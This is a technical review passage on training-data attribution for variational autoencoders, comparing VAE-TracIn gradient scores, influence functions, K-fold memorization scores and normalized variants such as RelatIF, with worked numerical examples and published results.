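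Random codes also add noise to the score. The noise averages out to zero if the codes for $x_i$ and $x'$ are independent. A self-influence score that uses the same gradient estimate on both sides is biased upward, because the squared length of a noisy vector is, on average, larger than that of its mean. The excess equals $1/m$ of the total variance of a single-code gradient. Using separate draws of the codes on the two sides would remove this bias.

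### Cost and published settings

The computation grows in proportion to the number of training images, checkpoints, sampled codes and parameters. Kong and Chaudhuri used 16 codes and 30 checkpoints from runs of 1.5 million training steps. Ranking the 60,000 MNIST training images for one $x'$ at those settings takes about 29 million passes through the decoder and back. If training used batches of 100, it would process 150 million images, so the ranking would take about a fifth as many passes as one training run. Leave-one-out retraining would take 60,000 complete runs.

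Memory can become the tighter limit. For a network with one million parameters, storing a gradient for each of 60,000 images at 30 checkpoints takes 7.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. It is more practical to compute the gradients for the images of interest first, then go through the training set once per checkpoint and keep only the dot products.

The method also requires checkpoints. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes this requirement for the wider group of methods that differentiate through training steps. Many developers release only a model's final parameters. VAE-TracIn can still run on these alone, but it then relies entirely on the small gradients left at the end of training.

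Thirty checkpoints over 1.5 million steps is an average of one every 50,000 steps. With batches of 100, training would go through MNIST about 83 times between checkpoints, whereas the derivation of TracIn assumes one visit to each example. The score therefore samples the training history sparsely, and can fail to reflect changes in the sign of the dot product between two images' gradients that occur between checkpoints.

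### Three checks on the scores

Kong and Chaudhuri first tested whether a training image is its own strongest proponent. This was true for 99–100% of cases on MNIST but only about 60% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

The CIFAR-10 result looks poor, possibly because a dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If $x_i$ has a gradient of length 1 and another image has one of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees to it, the other image scores 1.5 on $x_i$, while $x_i$ scores 1 on itself. A few images with very large gradients could therefore outrank many others.

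It is also unclear whether a correct method should always pass, because a training point in a Gaussian cluster need not be its own strongest proponent even under exact refitting. A method can also pass without being accurate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, rescales gradients to unit length so that outliers do not dominate the scores. The dot product of a rescaled gradient with itself is 1, the highest possible value, so every image would be its own strongest proponent, or tied for first, even if the scores predicted nothing about retraining.

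The second check used 90 blends of two MNIST digits. VAE-TracIn ranked the main component first in 42–47% of cases, compared with 63% for a nearest-neighbour search. VAE-TracIn ranked the minor component higher than the search did.

Nearest-neighbour search has an advantage in finding the main component of a blend because the blend lies closer to it. If $x' = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2$ and the pixel distance between the two originals is $D$, the blend is $0.25D$ from $x_1$ and $0.75D$ from $x_2$. Many unrelated digits may be closer to the blend than $x_2$ is. VAE-TracIn ranks the minor component better, which suggests that gradients capture some shared content that whole-image distance misses. But this check relies on the assumption that the components of a blend are the images with the most influence on it, and only retraining could confirm that.

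The third check is closer to the quantity TracIn approximates. Kong and Chaudhuri compared VAE-TracIn's estimates with the actual changes in loss between consecutive checkpoints during the first 1,000 steps of training. They found correlations of 0.61 to 0.93, so a linear fit would explain about 37% to 86% of the variation in loss changes. Garima and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.978 for their step-by-step test on an MNIST classifier.

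A thousand steps are less than 0.1% of the full 1.5 million. The change in loss between checkpoints also combines the effects of all the images used in the interval, so the totals could match well even if the method misestimates the influence of individual images.

None of the three checks compares a single image's score with the result of leaving that image out and retraining. Such a comparison would need repeated runs because training twice on the same dataset can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). The evidence supports VAE-TracIn for finding images whose gradients are related during training, but it does not establish how well the scores predict the effect of removing an image.

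### Sources of error

Kong and Chaudhuri suspected that unstable Hessian-vector products made Koh and Liang's method inaccurate for VAEs. An experiment on a related model suggests that other causes may also have contributed. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) examines an eight-layer autoencoder on MNIST. The model compresses each image to a 30-number code and reconstructs the image from it. Unlike a VAE, it has no random codes and no KL term.

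The experiment removed each of 20 randomly chosen images separately and measured how much the network's outputs differed between successive versions of the removal problem. The largest difference, 20.7, was between retraining from the original starting parameters and continuing from the trained ones. The damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible by keeping the parameters near their trained values, accounted for 14.3. Another 11.4 arose because training had stopped before convergence, so further training changes the model even without removing an image. The linear approximation contributed almost nothing, and the approximate solution of the Hessian equation contributed 0.3.

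On this evidence, a more stable solver would have done little to bring the estimates closer to retraining. But the result does not rule out Kong and Chaudhuri's explanation, because the autoencoder experiment replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature and is therefore easier to work with. A VAE also adds sampling noise to every Hessian-vector product. A VAE may have both problems, and fixing the numerical one would still leave the gap between the Hessian formula and retraining.

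VAE-TracIn ignores curvature, so it doesn't need the inverse Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues treat a plain gradient product, like the one VAE-TracIn uses, as an influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

The optimizer is another source of error. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but VAEs are often trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Suppose a training image has gradient $(10, 0.1)$ and a second image has gradient $(0.1, -5)$. Their dot product is $+0.5$, so TracIn classifies the training image as a proponent. If 10 and 0.1 are also the typical gradient sizes for the two parameters, Adam rescales the training image's gradient to about $(1, 1)$. Its dot product with the second image's gradient is then about $0.1 - 5 = -4.9$, which makes the training image an opponent.

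In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They removed an image from a single training step, continued the run otherwise unchanged, and compared the change in final loss with two estimates. One came from an efficient version of Hara and colleagues' method, which assumes plain gradient descent, and the other from the paper's own version, adapted to AdamW. The values below are rank correlations between the estimates and the measured changes for MNIST classifiers.

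| Network | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Adapted to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered more. At the higher rate, both estimates ranked images poorly. Error also grew with the number of steps remaining after the removal, because each step adds a small error. The experiments used classifiers, and the estimates included curvature terms that VAE-TracIn leaves out, so the numbers do not transfer directly, but they are a reason to be cautious about scores from VAE runs of 1.5 million steps, especially with an adaptive optimizer.

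### Later use and newer estimators

In *TracInAD*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2022) tested VAE gradients outside image data by using them to detect anomalies. They trained VAEs only on normal records and scored each new record by the average TracIn influence that a random sample of training records had on it. They expected training records to be proponents of normal records, and opponents or only weak proponents of anomalies. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which avoids the optimizer mismatch.

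The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.6 on a thyroid dataset. The best competing methods scored 76.8, a difference well within the standard deviation of 5.4 across runs. The method scored lower than the best competitor on three other datasets: 98.8 against 99.2 and 82.1 against 99.4 on two network-intrusion datasets, and 54.6 against 61.8 on a heart arrhythmia dataset.

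These results do not test whether the method credits the right training records. Averaging the scores over a sample gives the dot product of the new record's gradient with the sample's average gradient, so errors in individual scores can cancel. The experiments do help in choosing the number of codes. Thimonier and colleagues used 32 codes per record for the arrhythmia data and 8 for the thyroid data, but on the two larger datasets a single code worked as well as more.

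Thimonier and colleagues define influence with the opposite sign from Kong and Chaudhuri. They also print a VAE formula whose KL term uses $p(z|x')$, the true distribution of codes given the record, instead of the prior $p(z)$ used in the ELBO.

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, improve TracIn by giving each layer or other group of parameters its own weight in the dot product. No list of truly influential examples exists to learn the weights from, so they start with an existing method's ranking and provisionally treat its top $k$ examples as correct. They then adjust the weights to raise those examples' average score relative to the overall size of the scores, updating the top $k$ as they go.

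Li and colleagues tested how well the resulting scores predicted the behaviour of models trained on different subsets of the data. For TracIn on an image classifier, the correlation rose from 11.4% to 23.9%. For a diffusion model trained on part of CIFAR-10, it rose from 1.4% to 8.5%. They also tested language models, but not VAEs.

Learned weights would suit a VAE well, because VAE-TracIn adds the encoder and decoder products with equal weight although the two networks do different jobs. Setting the decoder's weight to zero would restrict the score to the encoder, much as Crabbé and van der Schaar do when they explain latent codes. But weights learned from VAE-TracIn's own rankings could reinforce its mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their weights inherit some of the biases of the attribution method used to learn them.

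VAEs are still widely used inside latent diffusion models, which generate a latent code by removing noise and then decode it into an image. Research on these systems sometimes uses "influence" in another sense. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) uses it to mean how much each coordinate of a latent code contributes to the decoder's local distortion. That measure helps show where a model may have memorized data, but it does not score individual training images.

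## Self-influence and memorization in VAEs

A training image has high self-influence if the model fits it much better because it was trained on it. This is close to what people fear when they ask whether a generative model has memorized someone's photograph. In 2021, Van den Burg and Williams measured this effect in VAEs by retraining, while Kong and Chaudhuri estimated it from gradients. Their results seem to conflict over whether the most memorized images are also the ones the model fits worst.

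### Memorization as a local effect

Van den Burg and Williams use "memorization" to mean that including an image in the training set makes the model assign higher probability to images like it, in a region with too few other images to generalize from.

Overfitting, by contrast, is a property of the whole model. It usually comes from training for too long or with too high a learning rate, and it makes the average loss higher on test images than on training images. A model can generalize well to common faces while its density around one unusual face depends on a single photograph. The two are still related, because self-influence averaged over all training images is roughly the gap between test and training loss. Overfitting therefore raises the mean of the self-influence distribution, while memorization appears in its upper tail.

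Duplicates cause another kind of copying. If a dataset contains ten near-identical pictures of a car, a model will give that car extra weight and generate it more often. Van den Burg and Williams noticed that the published samples of two diffusion models include cars that appear several times in CIFAR-10. They set aside this kind of copying, which leave-one-out measures largely miss.

A memorized image may also have an ordinary likelihood under the trained model, even if a model trained without it would assign it a very low likelihood.

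### The memorization score

Let $P(x|\mathcal{D})$ be the probability of an image $x$ after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over training runs with different starting parameters and batches. With $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ for the dataset without $x_i$, the memorization score is

$$M_i = \log P(x_i|\mathcal{D}) - \log P(x_i|\mathcal{D}_{-i}).$$

A score of 10 means training on the image made it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. With only one training run with the image and one without it, and a loss of exactly $-\log p(x)$, the score would equal self-influence.

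Van den Burg and Williams estimate a VAE's $p(x)$ by drawing 128 or 256 codes from the encoder and averaging $p(x|z)\,p(z)/q(z|x)$. The logarithm of this average is closer to the true log-likelihood than the ELBO is, so the score depends less on the encoder's accuracy.

Computing the score directly for CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each missing image, would take half a million training runs. The K-fold estimator, which borrows its design from cross-validation, needs far fewer:

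1. Split the training images at random into $K$ folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, train a VAE on all the other folds and compute the log-probability of every image, including those in the missing fold.
3. Repeat with new random splits until there are $L$ splits and $LK$ models. Each image then has $L(K-1)$ models that trained on it and $L$ that did not.
4. Average the image's probability over the models that trained on it and take the logarithm. Do the same for the models that did not, and subtract the second result from the first.

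Van den Burg and Williams used $K = L = 10$, which gives 100 models. They used the same models for every image, since each image is in the training data of 90 models and is left out of the other 10. The main results took about 200 hours on one desktop computer.

With $K = L = 2$, for example, there are four models. Suppose an image has log-probabilities of $-100$ and $-102$ under the two models that trained on it, and $-110$ and $-115$ under the other two. The logarithm of the average probability is $-100.6$ for the first pair and $-110.7$ for the second, so the score is 10.1. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give $-101$ and $-112.5$, a difference of 11.5. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) averages the log-probabilities in an otherwise very similar definition for diffusion models.

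Averaging probabilities can inflate the score. If an image's log-probability varies by much more than 1 between runs, the run with the highest value dominates the average, and the highest of 90 values is normally above the highest of 10. If training on an image had no effect and its log-probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10, its expected score would be about 7 instead of 0. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

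Using folds also changes what the score measures, because a model trained without one CIFAR-10 image is also trained without the 4,999 others in its fold. The score therefore includes the effect of losing any similar images among them. Duplicates still score low, because when one copy is held out, the other remains in the training data about nine times out of ten.

### What the scores look like in trained VAEs

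Van den Burg and Williams trained VAEs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and found these approximate scores:

| Dataset | Learning rate | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | −18 | 4.4 | 210 |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | −13 | 3.5 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | −180 | 97 | 900 |
| CelebA | 0.001 | −450 | 60 | 6,500 |

A score of 900 implies an enormous ratio of probabilities. Averaged over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.29 per number, which makes the density of each number about a third higher. The median score of 97 makes it about 3% higher. Some of the CIFAR-10 images with the highest scores look odd, and others look much like the images with low scores.

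A negative score means that an image was more probable under models that had not trained on it. This could not happen if training found the exact minimum of its loss and only one image were left out. The full model would have the lowest total loss with the image included, and the retrained model would have the lowest total without it, so the image's own loss could not fall when it was removed. When a whole fold is left out, the same argument applies only to the fold's total loss, so individual images can still have negative scores. Real training also stops short of the minimum and varies from run to run, which can make scores negative too.

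Scores from different datasets are not comparable, since log-densities depend on the data and the form of the decoder. The two MNIST rows are comparable, and they show that a VAE can memorize an image without overfitting. A gap opened between training and test loss at the higher learning rate but not at the lower one, where one image still scored about 80. Its log-probability was about $-178$ without it in the training set and about $-97$ with it, and $-97$ is roughly the average for other images of the same digit.

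Many other images are like that one. Van den Burg and Williams labelled the 5% of CelebA faces with the highest memorization scores, about 8,100 images, as highly memorized. Faces with a low probability under the model were more likely to be in this group, but more than half of the group had log-probabilities within the central 90% of the whole dataset, so these faces can't be identified from the trained model's probabilities alone.

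Memorization also starts early. On MNIST, the 95th and 99.9th percentiles of the score rose during training at both learning rates. At the higher rate, they were already large before a gap appeared between training and test loss, and they grew more slowly later. Stopping training when the gap appears would therefore be too late to prevent much of the memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* likewise reports that validation loss alone cannot reveal memorization in diffusion models, and proposes using the loss's curvature to decide when to stop training.

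In *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025) repeated the MNIST measurement with the same settings. They compared the 95th percentile of the score with a mutual-information term from their theory, which measures how much a generated image reveals about a training image beyond what the latent code reveals. The two curves had similar shapes over 100 epochs, and the new term needs no held-out images. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whatever their causes. The term is also a single number for the whole training set, so it cannot show which images the model memorized.

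*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite timing in autoencoders, with memorization in the first epochs giving way to generalization. Its measure relies on attractors, the latent codes at which repeated decoding and encoding settles, which are few early in training and then grow in number. Where repeated reconstruction ends up and how much an image's probability depends on its presence in the training set can change in opposite directions.

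### Memorized images and generated copies

A common way to look for memorization is to draw samples from a model and find each sample's nearest neighbour in the training set. Van den Burg and Williams compared a similar measure with their memorization score. For each training image, they divided the distance to the nearest validation image by the distance to the nearest generated image. A ratio above 1 means the generated image is closer, which suggests memorization. They found no strong relationship between this ratio and the memorization score on CelebA or MNIST.

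Pixel distance is part of the problem, because shifting a copied image by a few pixels can hide the copying. A ratio above 1 can also arise without any copying. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) gives an example in which the data come from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and the model never sees the training set but generates points closer to the centre. Its samples lay 1.77 from the nearest training point on average, compared with 2.14 for held-out real points. This counted as strong evidence of copying under an established test, although the samples were just as close to real points outside the training set. VAE samples are often blurred towards an average, so the same effect could easily raise their ratio.

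Majhi and Bagchi instead test whether samples are closer to training images than to held-out ones, and compare the result with what they get after shuffling the training and held-out labels. They applied this to six VAEs trained on 200 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 500 samples from each model. They counted a sample as a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images, and found no copies. Some of the tests still found that samples from the VAEs trained on 200 or 500 images were closer to the training images, so those models depended measurably on their training sets without reproducing them.

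A model can have high memorization scores without producing copies of its training images. The MNIST images were black and white, so $-97$ is the log-probability of one exact pattern of pixels, and the model would generate that pattern about once in $10^{42}$ samples. If the image had been left out of training, the model would generate it about once in $10^{77}$ samples. Near-copies are more likely than exact ones, but the score does not include them. The sampling result is also limited, because 500 samples can come close to only a small fraction of 50,000 training images, and a copy of one rare image could easily go unnoticed.

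### Ways to limit memorization

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Van den Burg and Williams point out that this caps every image's leave-one-out score at $\varepsilon$. The cap does not apply to the K-fold estimate, which removes thousands of images at a time. Low scores on one dataset also do not imply differential privacy, which must hold for all datasets.

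Their other proposal is to add an outlier component to the model, such as a very wide Gaussian that gives every image a small probability. This component can account for part of an atypical image's probability, so the rest of the density needs to change less to fit the image. In the MNIST example, a wide component with a weight of 1% that gave the image a log-probability of $-150$ would keep the image's total log-probability above about $-155$. If the value after training stayed at $-97$, the score would be at most about 58, down from 81. Van den Burg and Williams did not test either proposal. Their experiments support only one measure, a lower learning rate, which reduced the highest MNIST score from 210 to 80.

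### Self-influence from gradients

Kong and Chaudhuri studied the same question using VAE-TracIn, the sum of gradient dot products described in the previous section. For self-influence, they used only the last checkpoint, with 16 random codes per image. The estimate then reduces to the squared length of an image's loss gradient at the end of training.

Images with high self-influence tended to have high loss, and many were hard to recognize or had high contrast. This pattern is partly due to how self-influence is estimated. With a Gaussian decoder, doubling every pixel's reconstruction error quadruples both the squared-error loss and the squared length of the decoder's gradient. High-contrast images have pixel values far from the average, so their reconstruction errors can be larger.

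Self-influence can be used to find images that do not belong in a dataset. Kong and Chaudhuri added 1,000 images from EMNIST, which extends MNIST with handwritten letters, to MNIST, and 1,000 CelebA faces to CIFAR-10. They then ranked all the images by self-influence and computed the AUC, the probability that a random added image ranks above a random original one, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. The AUC was 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for CIFAR-10. With 64-dimensional latent codes, the VAEs gave slightly lower values of 0.858 and 0.735.

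These rankings are clearly better than chance, but anyone using them to find the planted images would still have to check many original images. An AUC of 0.887 means that an average planted image ranks below 11.3% of the originals, or about 6,800 images in a set of 60,000. At an AUC of 0.760, it ranks below 12,000 in a set of 50,000. Because self-influence follows the loss so closely, ranking by loss alone might do nearly as well, and computing the loss takes only a forward pass through the model.

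Removing the top-ranked images had little effect on test loss. When Kong and Chaudhuri removed up to 1,024 of them and retrained, the test loss fell from $4.24 \times 10^{-3}$ to between $4.17 \times 10^{-3}$ and $4.21 \times 10^{-3}$, an improvement of 0.7% to 1.7%. The improvement did not grow steadily as they removed more images, and variation between training runs could plausibly produce differences of this size. A large improvement would have been surprising, since self-influence measures an image's effect on its own loss, not on the loss of test images.

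### Whether the two sets of results agree

Kong and Chaudhuri describe their findings as consistent with those of van den Burg and Williams. The findings agree in one respect, because images with a low probability under the model were over-represented among the highly memorized ones. But most of the highly memorized CelebA faces had ordinary probabilities, and a ranking that follows the loss after training would tend to put them far from the top.

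Van den Burg and Williams note that VAE-TracIn applies to one trained model, while their score averages over many models with the same architecture. Averaging removes the randomness of a single run, but that probably doesn't explain why the methods disagree about loss. The more important difference is when each method evaluates the loss. The memorization score is an image's loss under models trained without it minus its loss under models trained with it, so an image can score high if it is very improbable before the model trains on it, even if its loss is ordinary afterward. A gradient from the last checkpoint describes only the model that has already trained on the image, and it is small if that model has learned to reconstruct the image well.

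A toy model with two parameters illustrates the difference. The first parameter, $a$, affects almost only image A, whose loss is $\frac12(a-4)^2$. The rest of the training objective adds only a weak penalty, $0.025a^2$, so training ends at $a = 3.81$, close to the value of 4 that minimizes image A's loss. The second parameter, $b$, affects image B, with loss $\frac12(b-2)^2$, and 1,000 other images, with loss $\frac12 b^2$ each. Training ends at $b = 0.002$, barely above the value of 0 it would reach without image B.

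| Image | Loss after training | Loss when left out | Self-influence | Squared gradient after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | 8.000 | 7.98 | 0.036 |
| B | 1.996 | 2.000 | 0.004 | 3.99 |

The model has memorized A and failed to fit B. True self-influence is about 2,000 times as large for A as for B, but the squared gradient is 110 times as large for B. Dividing each squared gradient by the curvature of the total loss, as Koh and Liang's formula does, gives 0.035 for A and 0.004 for B. This correctly ranks A above B, but A's value is still far too low. Including earlier checkpoints would not necessarily help, because A's squared gradient is 16 at the start, if $a$ begins at zero, but shrinks as the model learns the image, while B adds about 4 at every checkpoint.

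Real VAEs share most parameters among many images, so few cases will be this extreme. Still, an image can have a high loss because the model never learned it, and the gradient score does not distinguish such images from memorized ones. Neither paper ranked one VAE's images by both measures, which would show how often the two disagree. Until someone does, VAE-TracIn self-influence is better suited to finding images that a VAE fits badly, including corrupted or misplaced ones. The K-fold score is safer for privacy, because a low gradient score is no evidence that an image wasn't memorized.

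## Which training images help or hurt a VAE on a given image

VAE-TracIn can also rank training images by their influence on an image the model has never seen. Kong and Chaudhuri did this for 128 randomly chosen test images, with separate VAEs for MNIST, for CIFAR-10 and for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For each test image, they counted the 0.1% of training images with the highest scores as its strongest proponents and the 0.1% with the lowest scores as its strongest opponents, which is 60 of each for MNIST. They trained the VAEs with plain stochastic gradient descent, as TracIn assumes.

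### Opponents that show the same digit

The MNIST VAE never receives the digit labels, but the labels help to describe what the rankings contain. Kong and Chaudhuri report these figures for three sizes of latent code:

| Latent dimensions | Proponents with the same digit | Opponents with the same digit | Latent distance to proponents | Latent distance to opponents | Latent distance to all training images |
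|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 81.9% | 37.3% | 0.94 | 1.78 | 2.54 |
| 96 | 84.0% | 43.3% | 0.94 | 1.84 | 2.57 |
| 128 | 82.1% | 40.3% | 0.76 | 1.29 | 2.23 |

Of the strong proponents, 82% show the same digit as the test image, as do 40% of the strong opponents. Since about 10% of the training images show any given digit, a training image of the test digit is about 40 times as likely as an image of another digit to be a strong proponent, and about six times as likely to be a strong opponent. For test images of 0, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, the strongest opponents very probably show the same digit, while for 1, 3, 5 and 8 they seem equally likely to show the same digit or a different one.

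The proponents look very similar to the test image. The opponents often show the same digit in another style, for example a 2 with much thicker strokes. Both groups are closer to the test image in latent space than the average training image is, and distant images have scores near zero.

In a Gaussian cluster, same-cluster opponents arise because points on opposite sides of the mean pull it in opposite directions. In a VAE, similar images share weights and can pull those weights in opposite directions. For a fully connected layer, an image's gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the error $e$ that backpropagation delivers to the layer's output. If we ignore the averaging over random codes, that layer's contribution to the score of $x_i$ on $x'$ is

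$$(e_i \cdot e')\,(a_i \cdot a').$$

Two images with nearby latent codes produce similar inputs in every decoder layer, so the second factor tends to be large. The sign of the influence depends on whether their errors agree. Suppose a thick 2 and a thin 2 have almost the same code. At a pixel on the edge of the stroke, the thick 2 has the value 1, the thin 2 has the value 0, and the decoder outputs 0.5 for both. The errors are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, so their product is $-0.25$. If there are many such pixels, the two images are strong opponents. An image with a very different code usually has a smaller second factor, so it has little influence.

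With a classifier, a user can check whether a strong opponent is mislabeled or looks like a member of another class. The thick 2 has no label in the VAE's training data, and nothing is wrong with it. It shows the user only that the model's fit is a compromise between two kinds of 2. Removing the thick 2s would probably improve the fit to thin 2s and worsen the fit to other thick 2s, so a list of opponents is a poor guide to which images to delete.

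Such a list could still help a developer see which variation the model fails to separate. If thick digits are the main opponents of thin ones, a larger decoder might help, as might a lower weight $\beta$ on the KL term, which lets the codes spread out. Kong and Chaudhuri found that proponents and opponents were more clearly concentrated near the test image at $\beta = 4$ than at lower values. But they did not test either remedy, or remove the opponents and retrain to see whether the loss on the test image fell.

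Training examples that resemble an output can also have negative influence on it in other generative models. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this for some training pieces in music generation.

### Large norms on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the latent codes of the strongest proponents have an average norm (length) of 7.42, compared with 5.06 for all training images and 3.89 for the strongest opponents. Kong and Chaudhuri give a spread of 1.18 for the whole training set. They call it a standard error, but with 50,000 images it can only be a standard deviation, so the strongest proponents' average is two standard deviations above the training-set mean.

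Images with large norms tend to be very bright, high in contrast or otherwise unusual. The proponents match the test image's colours in object and background and are often brighter, while the opponents have very different colours. Many proponents also belong to the test image's class.

The effect is weaker in the VAEs that were each trained on a single class, where the proponents' norms exceed the average by 14% to 26%, compared with 47% for the VAE trained on the full dataset. Kong and Chaudhuri suspect that the full-dataset VAE underfits, and underfitting lengthens gradients.

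In the decoder's first layer, the input $a$ is the latent code itself, so for a given error, doubling the code's length doubles the gradient. The dot product rewards that extra length, while the cosine of the angle between two gradients ignores it. Take a test image with gradient $(1, 0)$ and two training images with gradients $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(5, 5)$:

| Training gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
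|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 0.71 |

The first training image's gradient points in almost the same direction as the test image's, but the second training image's gradient has the larger dot product because it is nearly eight times as long. It would also have the larger dot product for an unrelated test image with gradient $(0, 1)$.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, give a general condition for this. A training image $j$ outranks image $i$ whenever

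$$\|g_i\| < \|g_j\|\cos(g', g_j),$$

where $g'$ is the test gradient. If $g_j$ is 20 times as long as $g_i$, a cosine just above 0.05 is enough. In their classifiers, very few training images had such long gradients, but the dot product selected those few again and again.

Kong and Chaudhuri's averages imply that many images recur in their VAE rankings, though they do not report how often. The 50 strongest proponents for each of 128 test images make 6,400 places in total. If the norms are roughly normally distributed, only about 1,100 training images have a norm above 7.42, yet they fill about half of the places, so each would appear nearly three times on average.

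Training images with large gradient norms are mostly proponents, so their gradients must mostly point in directions shared by many test images. A large norm alone would not make an image a proponent, because a long gradient pointing away from the test gradient would make it a strong opponent. The strongest opponents, however, have smaller norms than average.

The norm effect also makes it less reliable to compute scores only for training images similar to the test image, a shortcut Kong and Chaudhuri suggest for large datasets. This would find most of the strong proponents and opponents on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it could miss bright images that score highly without being especially similar.

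### What normalized scores gain and lose

One remedy is to divide each score by a measure of the training image's overall effect on the model. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, start from Koh and Liang's influence function and ask which training image would change the loss on $x'$ most if the parameters could move only a small fixed distance. The answer is the image with the largest absolute value of

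$$\frac{I(x_i, x')}{\|\theta_{-i} - \theta\|},$$

where the influence function supplies both the numerator and the denominator. This is the change in loss per unit of parameter movement. A second version divides by the square root of the image's self-influence, which limits the change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters.

*RelatIF* tests how much this reduces repetition, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small classifier. The five strongest proponents of each test image came from only 4,869 training images when ranked by ordinary influence, and from 26,381 when ranked by the first normalized score. The images selected by the normalized score were also more typical. The classifier gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.91, compared with 0.51 for those selected by ordinary influence.

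Barshan and colleagues also measured what normalization does to the effect of removal. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST, took 100 test images, removed the strongest proponent of each in turn, and retrained:

| How the removed image was chosen | Change in loss on the test image | Distance the parameters moved | Combined change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
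| Normalized by parameter movement | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Normalized by self-influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Normalization reduced the effect on the test image by about a fifth and the effect on the rest of the model about tenfold. With standard errors of 0.0023 to 0.0028, the reduction on the test image is uncertain, but the reduction on the rest of the model is clear. The model was simple enough for influence functions to work well, so the result might be less favourable for a VAE.

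Without the Hessian, the first normalized score ranks training images by the cosine between gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls this the "no-curvature" limit of RelatIF. In one of the paper's examples, the cosine selected training images that looked like the test image, while influence functions selected unusual images with high loss.

Hanawa and colleagues compared the scores on classifiers for images, text and tables. They checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the test example. On average, the classes matched in 99.6% of cases for the cosine, 77.9% for a version of RelatIF, 70.1% for the dot product and 37.2% for the influence function.

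Much of the cosine's success here comes from the labels. In logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the prediction errors, and the second factor is never negative for two examples of the same class. A VAE's loss has no such factor, so a harder test is more informative. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two larger ones, trained on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example shared the test example's original class. It did in 75.3% of cases with the cosine and 40.3% with the dot product.

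These tests measure whether an explanation looks reasonable to a person, not whether it predicts the effect of retraining. If the dot products in the earlier example were accurate, a small step on the image with gradient $(5, 5)$ would change the test loss more than five times as much as an equal step on the other image. The cosine does not show this difference. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) compares scores with the results of training finished models further, and the dot product generally matches those results better than the cosine does.

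Normalization also means we can no longer add the scores of a small group of images to estimate, to a first approximation, the effect of removing the whole group. With several checkpoints, it can even change the sign of an image's total score. Suppose the dot product is $+4$ at one checkpoint, where the two gradient lengths multiply to 20, and $-1$ at another, where they multiply to 2. The dot products add up to $+3$, but the cosines are $+0.2$ and $-0.5$, which add up to $-0.3$, so normalization changes the image from a proponent to an opponent.

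When a VAE reconstructs an image almost perfectly, the image's gradient is close to zero, so noise from sampling codes can determine the gradient's direction. A dot product gives such an image little weight, but cosine similarity gives the noisy direction as much weight as any other.

Normalizing gradients is easier to justify in diffusion models, where gradient length depends heavily on the noise level. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) treats this effect as an artefact of training and renormalizes to reduce it. A VAE has no noise levels, so a long gradient is better evidence about the image and how badly the model fits it.

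Subtraction is an alternative to division. Han and colleagues standardize the scores for each generated output, then split each training item's score into three parts: its average over all outputs, the difference between that and its average over a cluster of similar outputs, and the remainder for the single output. Suppose a bright image has standardized scores of 4.5, 4 and 3.5 on three test images in one cluster. The part shared across the cluster is 4, and the parts specific to each test image are 0.5, 0 and $-0.5$. The $-0.5$ does not make the bright image an opponent of the third test image, because its full score there is still well above zero.

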